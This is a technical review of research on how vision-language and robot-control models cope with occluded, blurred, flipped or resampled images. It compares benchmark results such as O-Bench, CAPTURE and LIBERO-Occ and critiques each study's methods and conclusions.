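Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, showed photographs to 27 people and 24 image-recognition networks through randomly placed circular openings. Between 7% and 100% of each picture was visible, and participants and networks chose among 16 categories, such as dog or car. Networks trained on images with captions did better than people on heavily covered pictures. Most networks trained on images alone lost accuracy steeply.

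The people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so their score is not the best that human vision can do. The caption-trained networks, which the paper calls "vision language models", are image encoders, some of them versions of CLIP, and the researchers tested them as ordinary classifiers. Tousi and colleagues suggest that linguistic context helps these networks infer the hidden parts of objects. But the networks were given no text during the test, and one network trained on more than 100 million images without captions also beat the human average. The amount of training data could explain the result just as well.

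The networks also made different mistakes from people. The two most human-like networks agreed with people on which categories were confused with each other about half as well as people agreed among themselves. A network can name a dog from an ear without inferring the rest of the dog, so even a score above the human one is no evidence of amodal completion.

### Describing the covered part of an object

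To ask about hidden parts with known answers, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, started from photographs in which the object of interest was fully visible and added another object that could cover part of it. GPT-4o suggested an object that might plausibly appear in the scene, and an image generator drew it on a transparent background. A program then made ten versions of the photograph with the new object pasted in at random sizes and positions, and GPT-4o picked the most natural one. From 40,000 of these pictures, the researchers kept 1,365 and wrote 4,588 questions about them. The pasted object doesn't always overlap the object in question, so a model can't answer just by detecting that something was pasted in.

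The benchmark, O-Bench, has five tasks. These are the percentages correct for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for people:

| Task | Example | Guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two objects | Does the sailboat hide part of the modern building? | 50.0 | 84.5 | 97.0 |
| Presence of occlusion | Is the bottle partly hidden? | 50.0 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
| Description of the whole object | Which of four descriptions fits the complete sign? | 25.0 | 66.3 | 91.3 |
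| Reasoning about the whole object | How many tyres does the truck have? | 25.0 | 51.1 | 84.0 |
| Share hidden | Is 5–10%, 10–15%, 15–20% or 20–25% of the van hidden? | 25.0 | 32.5 | 79.0 |
| Average | | 35.0 | 62.2 | 89.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 62.2%, about halfway between guessing (35.0%) and the human score (89.6%). The other 21 models, all from 2024 or 2025, averaged between 33.0% and 59.6%. GPT-4.1 scored 53.7% and Claude Opus 4 scored 51.2%.

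The human scores come from three volunteers, who each answered 500 different questions. With 300 answers per task, the sampling error is about five points or less, well below the gaps of 25 to 47 points on the last three tasks. But three people are too few to show how much people vary. The volunteers judged the hidden share to within five percentage points 79% of the time, which is surprisingly high, and I wonder whether others could match it.

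Descriptions of the whole object got worse as more of it was hidden. Averaged over the 22 models, accuracy was 57.3% when less than a fifth of the object was hidden and 36.8% when at least two fifths were. Guessing gets 25%, so the models' margin over chance fell by 63%. Some loss is inevitable when less is visible, and the paper doesn't split the human scores by the amount hidden, so it is unclear how much people's accuracy would fall. The paper also doesn't report how the models score without the image, although general knowledge could help with many of the descriptions.

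On one question, general knowledge should have helped the models but didn't. A sign with a wheelchair symbol was 44% hidden, and the four options combined a circular or semi-circular wheel with a rounded or angular figure. Only one of the 22 models chose the correct answer, a circular wheel with a rounded figure, whereas random guessing would have produced five or six correct answers. Most of the models probably described the visible fragment as if it were the whole symbol. In the tests with missing parts, models made the opposite mistake and reported kettle spouts that an editor had erased. A single sign is weak evidence, but it suggests that models don't always fill in what they expect.

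### Denying that anything is hidden

Half of the models wrongly answered "no" when asked whether the bottle was partly hidden. Most models detected fewer than half of the occlusions in this task. When the open models misjudged how much of an object was hidden, 61.1% of their errors were underestimates, compared with about 50% if the errors were random. Liu and colleagues call this an "overly conservative bias".

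Some of the errors may come from a habit of answering "no" whatever the picture shows. Claude Opus 4 scored 51.4% when asked whether an object was hidden and 72.2% when the question named both objects. Naming the second object may have helped it find the overlap. But the second task also swaps the two objects at random, asking for instance whether the building hides the sailboat, which makes "no" the right answer more often. Gemini 2.0 Flash did the reverse, scoring 70.9% on the first task and 52.5% on the second, as expected of a model that tends to answer "yes". Knowing how often each model wrongly answers "yes" (its false-alarm rate) would help to distinguish these habits from a failure to see the overlap.

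Reasoning before answering raised the average score by 5.1 to 5.3 points in the three models where the researchers could switch it on and off. Larger models did better only up to a point. InternVL3 rose from 46.0% with 14 billion parameters to 51.2% with 38 billion, then stayed at 51.0% with 78 billion. Qwen2.5-VL went from 48.3% with 32 billion to 47.1% with 72 billion. Liu and colleagues suspect that the vision encoder sets the limit. InternVL3's one clear gain came with a much larger encoder, but its language model also grew, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

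### Blurred edges as a cue to depth

To infer what is hidden, a viewer first has to work out which object is in front. The edge where two objects overlap belongs to the nearer one. If the nearer object is out of focus, that edge is blurred, even if the object behind it is sharp.

Herrington and Swift (2026) found in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that models tend to treat the sharper of two objects as the nearer one, so blurring the edge of the object in front can lead them to answer that it is behind.

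The code for the experiments, ANU Cybernetics' *vlm-perception*, draws two overlapping circles, one crisp and one blurred, and the model has to identify the one in front. The blurred circle is in front in half of the pictures, so a model that always chose the crisp circle would score 0% on those, 100% on the rest and 50% overall. Pictures without blur test whether the model can judge the overlap at all. The code supports Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models and the GPT-5.4 family, from late 2025 and early 2026.

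Herrington and Swift think the likely cause is a verbal rule, "sharp edge means closer". A model could also learn this regularity from photographs without putting it into words, since photographers often focus on a subject in the foreground and leave the background blurred. The code uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to search the models' written reasoning for the rule, but a model may state a rule that had no influence on its answer.

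### What removing an object would reveal

Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma (2026), in *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?*, tested six models from late 2025 and early 2026 on 3,034 questions about generated indoor scenes. These models are among the newest in this report with results on hidden objects. In the three occlusion tasks, the model had to say what would become visible if a given object were removed, which objects to remove to reveal another, or what would be visible through an object if it were transparent. In a fourth task, the model had to find the one swap that would put visible objects into a target order.

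| Model | Released | Remove one object | Fewest removals | Make it transparent | One swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 2026 | 44% | 44% | 44% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 23% | 24% | 24% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-VL (397B) | 2026 | 23% | 36% | 25% | 95% |
| Qwen3-VL (30B) | 2025 | 21% | 14% | 15% | 81% |
| GLM-4.6V | 2025 | 15% | 9% | 11% | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 2025 | 15% | 9% | 6% | 68% |

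The swap task depends on the order of the visible objects, so the swap scores are good evidence that the stronger models use configuration. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude from the other columns that the models do not internally represent which objects are in front of which.

The scores do not support so strong a conclusion. For removal and transparency, an answer counted as correct only if it named every hidden object and added none. A model that identified each of three objects 75% of the time, independently, would get the whole list right in 42% of cases, close to Gemini 3.1's score. The swap task, by contrast, requires only a single move. Because the scenes are flat pictures, what they hide can't be checked, so the answer key depends on the annotators' judgement. The results also don't include a human score for comparison.

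The researchers also measured where the smallest model's attention went in 163 of its failures. Less than 5% of its attention to the image went to the region at the correct depth. They take one third as the chance level because they divide the image into three regions, but the regions aren't the same size. If the correct region contained 4% of the image tokens, evenly spread attention would give it 4%. The analysis also leaves out the model's successes, so it can't show whether attention differed when the model answered correctly.

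### Counting a pattern that continues behind a box

*CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can infer completely hidden objects from the arrangement of the visible ones. The benchmark has 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns and 1,250 simple drawings of dots or squares. A black box covers part of each pattern, and the model must give the total number of objects, assuming that the pattern continues behind the box.

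In one photograph, the visible cans have these approximate positions, in pixels from the top left corner:

- top row: (59, 43), (219, 38), (356, 43), (522, 36)
- left column, below the first can: (63, 180), (73, 335)

The top row has four cans, and the left column has three including the corner. A full grid therefore has 4 × 3 = 12 cans, and the box hides six of them.

The error for each picture is

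error = |true number − answer| / (true number + answer) × 100%,

and the benchmark averages this over all pictures. An answer of 12 has an error of 0%, an answer of 10 has 2/22, or 9%, and an answer of six, the number of visible cans, has 6/18, or 33%. A reply without a usable number counts as 100%.

Counting the hidden cans tests the use of configuration more directly than covering scattered patches does. Aggregation alone gives six cans, because the hidden ones contribute no evidence. Scene context may suggest that cans are likely behind the box, but only the arrangement shows how many. A model could still guess correctly, and GPT-4o did tend to answer with common quantities such as 8, 9, 10 and 12.

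The four models are all from 2024. These are their average errors, in per cent:

| | Photographs, no box | Photographs, box | Drawings, no box | Drawings, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 19.0 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| InternVL2 (8B) | 26.2 | 32.9 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Molmo (7B) | 25.9 | 32.5 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| People | – | 3.8 | – | 0.9 |

The human figures come from three students and 100 pictures of each kind. Every model did worse with the box, but most of the error on photographs was present without it. The models counted poorly even when nothing was hidden.

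The drawings contain ten objects on average, with 2.7 of them hidden, so a counter that counted the visible objects perfectly but ignored the hidden ones would have an error of about 2.7 / (10 + 7.3), or 16%. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL did better than this, so they must have allowed for some of the hidden objects. They could have worked out the pattern, or just added two or three for the box. InternVL2 and Molmo did slightly worse than that counter.

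CountGD, a network trained to count visible objects, beat all four models on 149 photographs with boxes, with an error of 10.3%. When Pothiraj and colleagues gave CountGD's counts to the models, the models' errors fell considerably but generally stayed above CountGD's. Evidently, the models' estimates of the hidden objects were often worse than leaving those objects out.

Some of the errors came from misreading the layout. In an example from Pothiraj and colleagues, a photograph of 16 cups in a four-by-four grid, GPT-4o reasoned about rows and columns but got them wrong, reporting five visible cups in each row and adding two hidden columns.

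The researchers supplied the objects' positions as text to separate counting from inference. GPT-4o's error on photographs fell from 14.8% to 9.2% when it was given the positions of the visible objects, and to 2.9% when it was given the hidden positions as well. The average error for GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 fell from 25.7% to 17.3% and then to 10.0%. Difficulty in seeing the visible objects and in inferring the hidden ones thus seem to contribute about equally to the error. This split is only approximate, because a list of coordinates also makes the pattern easier to work out. With every position supplied, the model only has to count the entries in a list, which it can do without the image.

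### Reconstructing what the box hides

One possible remedy is to fill in the hidden area before counting. When Pothiraj and colleagues had an image generator paint over the box, Qwen2-VL's error fell by 6.7 points and InternVL2's by 1.8, but GPT-4o's rose by 1.1. The generator sometimes continued the pattern wrongly.

Arib, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visible Evidence*, reconstruct internal features instead of pixels. Their network, CountOCC, extends CountGD and is not a vision-language model. After other programs estimate which areas an occluder covers, CountOCC replaces its features for those areas with learned placeholders. It then updates each placeholder using the other placeholders, the features of the visible areas and a description of the objects to count. During training, the network learns to make the results match the features it would have computed from the uncovered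 picture.

On the CAPTURE photographs, the error was 37.7% for the original CountGD, 18.2% for CountGD retrained on partly covered pictures and 15.0% for CountOCC. Retraining accounts for 86% of the improvement, and CountOCC's reconstruction accounts for the rest. On street scenes with natural occlusion, the average miscount similarly fell from 31.8 objects to 14.3 with retraining and 10.7 with reconstruction.

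The CAPTURE figures need some caution, partly because the benchmark's photographs come from FSC-147, which Arib and colleagues also used for training. They describe the test as zero-shot, meaning without training on that benchmark, but unless they removed the overlap, the network was trained on uncovered versions of some test pictures. They also report 37.7% for CountGD, far above the 10.3% that Pothiraj and colleagues measured on a subset, so it isn't safe to compare CountOCC's 15.0% with GPT-4o's 14.8%.

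### Video seen through strips

In a video, the hidden part of a scene may become visible a moment later. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) turns each frame of a video into four mostly black frames. Each shows 24 of 128 vertical strips, or 19% of the picture, and the strips change from frame to frame so that all appear within a short time.

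On questions about the order of events, people scored 95% with the original videos and 92% with the strips. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) fell from 74% to 8%, and GPT-5-nano (2025) from 57% to 19%. Two Qwen2.5-VL models (2025) and LLaVA-NeXT-Video (2024) scored between 3% and 6% with the strips.

These scores come from a version of the test that offered "cannot determine" as an answer and counted it as wrong. Without that option, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 40% with the strips and GPT-5-nano 31%, so much of Gemini's drop probably came from declining to answer. The questions come from NExT-QA, which normally offers five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. The open models scored only 2% to 6% even when they had to choose. Scores that far below guessing suggest that these models often failed to give a valid answer, so the results are weak evidence about whether they can combine strips.

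People also have an advantage unrelated to reasoning, because human vision briefly retains each image and so blends quickly alternating strips into one picture. In a small trial with horizontal strips, people scored only 20%. The open models received just 64 frames from each video, which may have left gaps between the strips in their input.

A second test used a still image cut into quarters. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40% of the questions correctly when the quarters were shown one after another and 76% when all four were in one frame. Accuracy rose from 6% to 54% for the larger Qwen2.5-VL model and from 84% to 96% for people. Sethuraman and colleagues argue that this rules out general confusion about unusual input. But putting the quarters together seems to restore the ordinary picture, so only the sequence was unusual.

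Their examination of Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives a more specific explanation. Its encoder merges frames in pairs, and they found no attention between one pair and the next. When they showed part of a drawing of dots joined by lines in one pair and the rest in another, the model never reported the connection between the two parts, even when the line was ten pixels thick. It could still count objects when each pair showed half of the scene, but not when thin strips cut the objects up. The language model can apparently count whole objects across pairs but can't join fragments that the encoder processed separately.

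## Occlusion compared with blur, resampling and flipping

A black patch removes part of an image and leaves the rest unchanged, while blur, distortion and flipping alter every part, usually without hiding any of it completely. Saxena and colleagues tested both kinds of change on the same questions and found that occlusion was one of the less harmful. They concluded from the most harmful changes that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". But several of those changes damage fine detail or alter the correct answer, so the drops in performance are weak evidence of how well the models handle layout.

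Their 11 open models date from 2025 and early 2026. The comparisons below cover the nine that answered without reasoning first. They tested each model on 49 alterations, 42 at three strengths and seven at one, for a total of 133 settings. The later published version by Saxena and colleagues adds four models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same largest losses.

### How much occlusion costs

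The occlusions were random patches covering up to 25% of the picture, a grid mask with a density of up to 30%, and a central block with a ratio of up to 50%. The paper doesn't specify whether 50% means half of the area or half of the width and height, which would be a quarter of the area.

For each model, the paper lists only the five most harmful alterations at each strength. At the highest strength on MMBench, centre occlusion is on the list for three models. It lowered the score of Molmo2-4B by 9.0 points, Qwen3-VL-4B by between six and seven, and Qwen3-VL-30B by 5.7. Random and grid occlusion are on none of these lists, so they did less harm than the fifth alteration on each. These limits imply that no kind of occlusion lowered the nine models' scores by more than ten points on average. At the lowest strength, the largest listed loss from occlusion is 2.8 points.

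Centre occlusion removed 12% of Qwen3-VL-30B's visual gain and 21% of Molmo2-4B's. This fits the earlier result on POPE, where blacking out three quarters of the picture removed a third of a similar model's visual gain.

The scores come from 869 MMBench questions, a fifth of the benchmark. The sampling error of a loss depends on how many answers changed:

standard error = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n),

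where b is the share of answers that went from right to wrong, c is the share that went from wrong to right, and n is the number of questions. When mild glass blur cost Qwen3-VL-8B 8.2 points, b was 10.6% and c was about 2.4%, which gives a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. Averaging over nine models doesn't remove this error, because they all answered the same questions. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, add that many questions in current datasets barely distinguish one model from another, which hides real differences in robustness.

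### Why MMBench is more informative than MMMU-Pro

Images added 46.7 points to the average score on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so altering them has much less room to lower scores on MMMU-Pro. The MMMU-Pro sample is also smaller, at 532 questions, so a score of 35% has a margin of error of about four points.

One model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored slightly higher on MMMU-Pro, on average, when the images were altered. Its relative corruption error averaged −6.8% over all 133 settings, which Saxena and colleagues take as confirmation that it hardly uses the images. Since the model's visual gain was 7.1 points, this is an improvement of about half a point, or two or three questions. The model beat its original score in 74% of the settings, but every comparison uses that same original score. If it was a few questions too low by chance, most alterations would appear to help.

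Reasoning before answering makes the losses on this benchmark much larger. The ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% with intact images and never lost more than 9.0 points, while the version trained to reason scored 50.0% and lost up to 23.1 points. As with LLaVA-1.5 on charts, the weaker model looked more robust because its score was lower to begin with.

### What the alterations do to the pixels

These are average losses on MMBench for the nine models. Some of them are calculated from the paper's figures for each model family.

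| Alteration | What happens to the pixels | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, sixfold | The program enlarges the picture and computes new pixels from their neighbours | 30.7 |
| Elastic distortion, strongest | Pixels shift by random amounts, smoothed so that neighbours shift together | 25.3 |
| Zoom blur, strongest | The program averages copies of the picture at increasing magnification | 11.7 |
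| Vertical flip | The top row becomes the bottom row, and so on | 10.3 |
| Colour inversion | Each colour value v becomes 255 − v, as in a photographic negative | 10.1 |
| Glass blur, mildest | Neighbouring pixels swap places at random, with a light blur | 8.1 |
| Downsampling to 15% | The program shrinks the picture, which discards fine detail | 7.4 |
| Horizontal flip | Left and right change places | 6.9 |
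| Glass blur, strongest | The same swapping, with a heavier blur | 5.7 |
| Greyscale | Colours become shades of grey | 3.2 |

Vertical flipping did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded alterations did at their highest strength, including all three kinds of occlusion. At the other extreme, heavy JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point on average.

Elastic distortion is harder to interpret than its name suggests. In the usual method, which the software library mednet includes,

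new picture (x, y) = old picture (x + α·u(x, y), y + α·v(x, y)),

where u and v are smoothed random values and α sets how far the pixels move. With heavy smoothing, the picture bends like a rubber sheet and stays sharp. With light smoothing, nearby pixels scatter and the edges break up. The paper gives α, which rises from 30 to 180, but not the smoothing, so the 25-point loss could come from a bent layout or from broken detail.

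### Upsampling may remove most of the picture

Enlarging the pictures caused the largest losses in the study, up to 33.9 points, even though it removes no content and should be almost harmless. The InternVL-3.5 models lost 29 to 32 points, although InternVL's token count barely changes with input size, so an enlarged picture should give it much the same tokens as the original.

Saxena and colleagues attribute the drop in score after enlargement to artefacts from interpolation, which computes new pixels from existing ones. But downsampling to 15% destroys far more detail than enlargement does, and it lowered the score by only 7.4 points.

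A simpler explanation is that the program enlarged the picture and then cropped it to its original size. The standard corruption code for ImageNet, which the software library yamle reproduces, contains a similar function that cuts out the middle of a picture and enlarges it. Cropping after a sixfold enlargement would leave 1/36 of the picture, or about 3%. The milder settings, where the average losses were roughly 16 and 3 points, would leave 11% and 44%.

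The paper doesn't specify whether the pictures were cropped. There is some reason to doubt it, because the models kept about a third of their visual gain at the highest strength, which is a lot if only 3% of each picture remained. If cropping is the explanation, however, the most harmful "resampling" in the study is an extreme occlusion, and its results provide no evidence about spatial fragility.

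### Flipped pictures with the original answers

MMBench includes questions about where an object is, how two objects are positioned relative to each other and what a piece of text says. After a horizontal flip, a kettle to the left of a toaster appears to its right, and any text is mirrored. Colour inversion turns a red kettle cyan. Saxena and colleagues don't mention changing the answers to match, so a model that answers correctly for the altered image may lose points.

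The paper interprets the drop in performance from vertical flipping as a sign that models have strong priors about which way up things are. That is plausible, but testing it requires questions whose answers stay the same when the image is flipped, and the paper doesn't report results for those separately.

They also conclude that flips harm perception far more than reasoning, because a vertical flip lowered scores by 10.3 points on MMBench and 4.2 on MMMU-Pro. But the flip removed a larger share of the average visual gain on MMMU-Pro (about 35%) than on MMBench (about 22%). Many MMMU-Pro images are diagrams, and upside-down labels are hard to read.

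### Why mild glass blur did more harm than strong glass blur

Glass blur became less harmful as its strength increased. For the InternVL-3.5 models, the average loss fell from 9.8 points to 8.3 and then 7.1, and the Qwen models show the same trend. In the paper's list of settings, only the width of the blur changes between the three strengths. If the pixel swapping stays the same, a wider blur smooths away some of the speckle left by the swaps, so the encoder may receive a cleaner image at higher strengths.

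A test of combined alterations supports this. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, applied noise and blur to pictures in both orders. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 49.5% for pictures labelled noise plus blur and 25.1% for those labelled blur plus noise. If the labels list the steps in order, blurring last removed much of the noise.

Saxena and colleagues conclude more broadly that visible severity is a poor guide to difficulty, which is true when comparing different operations. Mild glass blur looks almost harmless but lowers scores by 8.1 points, while heavy JPEG compression looks bad but has almost no effect. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* that performance can even improve on degraded images.

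Within a single operation, strength predicts harm better than the paper suggests. The average relative corruption error on MMBench rose from 1.6% at the lowest strength to 4.0% at the middle and 9.7% at the highest. The paper counts a violation whenever a stronger setting does less harm than a weaker one, even if the difference is a single answer, and finds violations in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. If strength had no effect, 83% of cases would be violations by chance, ignoring ties. Saxena and colleagues argue that the violations can't be due to sampling because each alteration is fixed in advance, but fixing the alterations doesn't remove the error from using a sample of questions.

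### Is the weakness spatial?

Mild glass blur moves pixels only a short distance, so it keeps the layout of a scene almost perfectly, and downsampling keeps the layout too. A model that could answer from configuration alone should lose little accuracy under either, so the losses mean that these models also need local detail. This fits the explanation from Saxena and colleagues, who think the altered patches no longer have the statistics that the encoder learned in training. That is a weakness in processing patches, so the term "spatially fragile" is misleading.

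Rotation, shear and perspective distortion change the overall geometry most directly. On MMBench, none of them was among the five most harmful alterations for any model at any strength, even though the study rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees. The results by question type, averaged over all alterations, are consistent with this. Questions about image style suffered most, followed by comparisons of attributes, while questions about spatial relations between objects were not in the top five. However, each type has only a few dozen questions, and inverting a photograph's colours may change the right answer to a question about its style.

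A second benchmark, MLLM-IC, agrees that geometry matters little. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, tested 11 models, most of them old, with 40 kinds of corruption. "Geometric" here means one transformation applied to the whole picture, while "shape-changing" corruptions transform its regions separately. These are accuracies in per cent on a smaller version of the test:

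| Model | Clean | Geometric | Occlusion | Shape-changing | Compression | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 78.7 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 71.9 | 65.7 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 69.6 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 58.6 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 78.7 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.3 |
| Average of 11 | 65.0 | 63.9 | 61.5 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 55.1 |

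Occlusion lowered scores by 3.5 points on average, compared with 1.1 for geometric changes and 9.9 for blur. Compression lowered them by 8.8 points here but hardly at all in the other study. The two teams chose different strengths for their image changes, and MLLM-IC goes up to the limit of what people can still recognise, so the drops can't be compared directly across benchmarks.

MLLM-IC's "global context sensing" category covers the "overall atmosphere or general layout" of a scene, so it combines scene context with some configuration. On corrupted pictures, the 11 models averaged 69.4% in this category, the highest of five, and 53.0% on spatial perception, the lowest. The results don't include scores on clean pictures for each category, so they don't show that global context is the most robust ability. In a separate analysis of one model, DeepSeek-VL, going from the weakest to the strongest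 blur lowered recognition of objects and their parts by 25% and spatial perception by 17%. A semantically strong but spatially fragile model should have lost more on spatial perception.

Local detail also influences answers when the outline of an object is intact. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, used pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an elephant with the surface of bottles. They measured

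shape bias = answers by shape / (answers by shape + answers by texture).

The vision-language models chose shape over texture between 53% and 74% of the time on multiple-choice questions, compared with 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50. Texture still decided between a quarter and a half of the models' answers. This fits a weaker version of the "bag of patches" claim by Xia and colleagues, in which local texture matters a lot but doesn't replace shape.

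The losses are easiest to explain if the model aggregates evidence across patches. Moderate occlusion leaves most patches intact for the model to use, whereas glass blur slightly damages every patch.

Familiarity probably matters as well. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found models fairly robust to many common corruptions and suggests that this is because those corruptions are prevalent in training data. Heavily compressed photographs are common on the web, but hardly any pictures there have their neighbouring pixels swapped, as in glass blur. Training models on glass-blurred pictures and testing them again would show how much of the loss is due to unfamiliarity.

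Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose that corruptions differ in whether they damage shape or texture. Their method corrects a model's answers by comparing them with its answers to two altered copies of the picture, one showing edges and the other cut up like a jigsaw. Under occlusion, it raised accuracy from 81.7% to 95.3%. However, an older method that uses only a noisy copy reached 92.9%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on separating shape from texture. The size of the gain also suggests that the uncovered parts of the pictures often contained enough evidence to answer questions the unmodified model got wrong.

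### Moving, turning and resizing an object

In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied an object's position, size, orientation and background rather than damaging the picture. They tested whether 21 models could name the object, from 90 possible categories, and identify which of eight directions an arrow pointed. When they altered existing benchmarks, they used only changes that kept the right answer valid, which avoids the problem of flips invalidating it.

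The models did badly. When the object's position varied, GPT-4o named it correctly 31.5% of the time, and most of the others were below 10%. This makes the study's robustness scores hard to use. One of their components is

consistency = 1 − standard deviation of the score across variations,

and a model that is always wrong gets a perfect 1. Phi-3-Vision named 1.8% of rotated objects, barely above the 1.1% expected from guessing, and received a robustness score of 100.

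Fan and colleagues moved the object around the picture and found that models were more accurate when it was near the edge than in the centre. For arrows, Llama 3.2 scored 35.9% near the edge and 27.2% in the centre. In the 2024 LLaVA study, by contrast, the central image tokens mattered most. The edge result supports the earlier suggestion that the central tokens mattered because photographers put their subject there. Centre occlusion is probably harmful for the same reason. The size of the edge advantage is uncertain because Fan and colleagues' tables are inconsistent. LLaVA-1.5 gets 39.9% of the arrows right in one table and between 15% and 18% in another.

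Accuracy also fell as objects shrank, and levelled off at its lowest once an object filled about 1% of the picture.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the models tend to infer objects from context instead of perceiving them. They base this partly on the models' answers, which changed with the background in ways that matched what it showed. This suggests that the models use scene context, although a busy background could also make the object harder to pick out. The rest of the evidence comes from a reading test in which the researchers replaced letters in fluent text with wrong ones and blurred the text. The models tended to report the text that made sense, not the letters in the picture. The context in that test is the surrounding words, so the finding shows a language prior and has no bearing on how models use a scene.

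## Robots and vehicles with blocked or degraded views

Vision-language-action models take an image and an instruction and output movements for a robot arm or a route for a car. Each movement changes what the camera sees next, so errors can build up. A robot that misjudges a kettle's position may knock it over and then face a scene unlike any in its training examples. These models also receive other inputs, such as the robot's joint positions or the car's recent speed, and may rely on those more than on the camera.

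### Driving without a picture

He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested a driving model called Impromptu-VLA with and without images. Compared with the routes human drivers had taken in recordings, the model's planned routes were off by an average of 31.1 centimetres with the image and 33.3 without it, a 7% increase. When the model drove a simulated car in dangerous situations, removing the image cut its safety score by 15%, from 1.555 to 1.328.

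The prompt describes the car's movement over the previous three seconds, so the model can often predict the recorded route by assuming the car will carry on as before. In the simulator, carrying on can mean hitting a parked vehicle. In one example, the model slowed for the vehicle when it was given the image, but drove on without the image.

The 15% drop probably understates how much good driving depends on the image, because the car already drove badly with images, colliding in 77% of the scenarios. The heaviest downsampling lowered the score to 1.066, worse than with no image. But shuffling blocks of image tokens raised the score to 1.680, so small differences in this test may not mean much.

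### Objects that block a robot's camera

In *LIBERO-Occ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary objects block the camera's view. They started with LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. A program placed an extra object between the camera and its target (the object to be handled, its destination or both). The program rejected positions that hid the target almost completely, and replayed the original demonstration to check that the arm could still complete the task. This produced 2,000 test scenes.

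The severity of an occlusion is the share of the target's area that the camera can no longer see:

severity = (full area − visible area) / full area.

In each of LIBERO's four task groups, the least occluded quarter of scenes counts as "light" and the most occluded quarter as "heavy". The thresholds therefore vary by group: the upper limit for "light" is 60% of the target hidden in one group and 37% in another, while "heavy" starts at 80% to 89%.

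These are the success rates, in per cent, for five models from 2024 and 2025 that used only the fixed camera:

| Model | Nothing added | All blocked scenes | Object hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 88.3 | 57.1 | 47.8 | 81.9 | 28.0 |
| π0 | 89.3 | 49.3 | 40.8 | 70.8 | 25.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8 | 48.0 | 35.2 | 77.9 | 16.6 |
| OpenVLA | 92.7 | 40.7 | 28.9 | 67.5 | 13.4 |
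| π0.5 | 90.0 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 67.9 | 9.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT was the best model in the original scenes but succeeded only half as often in the blocked ones. Hiding the object lowered success rates much more than hiding the destination did. Li and colleagues suggest that the arm needs an object's exact position to grasp it but can put it down with less precision. The tasks with hidden destinations may also have been easier to begin with, but this can explain only part of the gap, since every model succeeded at least 79% of the time in every task group when nothing blocked the view.

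Most models did much worse under heavy occlusion than under light occlusion on tasks that tested generalisation to different objects. On tasks that tested different goals, several models' success rates collapsed under heavy occlusion. These results come from a plot of success by severity, without exact numbers.

The extra object might also distract the model or obstruct the arm. But when the models also received pictures from a camera on the robot's wrist, success rose by 2 to 8 points in the original scenes and by 22 to 46 points in the blocked ones. The extra object was still there, so much of the loss must have come from what the fixed camera couldn't see.

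### Acting on an imagined view

To recover some of this loss without a second camera, Li and colleagues trained a model to imagine the wrist camera's view. Their method, Viewpoint Imagination (VIM), generates a view v from the fixed camera's image o and the instruction l, then chooses an action a using all three:

p(v, a | o, l) = p(v | o, l) × p(a | o, v, l).

VIM succeeded in 65.1% of the blocked scenes, compared with 57.1% for UniVLA, whose world model it builds on. VIM did better whether the occluder hid the object, the destination or both. With real pictures from the wrist camera, it succeeded in 74.0%.

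An imagined view contains no new observation of the hidden area, because the model generates it from the image and instruction it already has. VIM must therefore make better use of the visible evidence or rely on what it learned in training about where things usually are. Those learned positions are often right in LIBERO, where starting positions within a task vary only slightly. But if someone has moved the kettle in a real kitchen, the model might still generate it in its usual place, and the robot would reach there.

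Li and colleagues acknowledge that the imagined view may be inaccurate when little is visible. In one experiment, they stopped training the model to generate views while it learned to act. The model then produced malformed output instead of an image, and every attempt at a task failed. This shows that the robot's actions depend on the imagined view, but it doesn't show how the robot behaves when that view is plausible but wrong. Moving the hidden object to an unusual place behind the occluder would test this.

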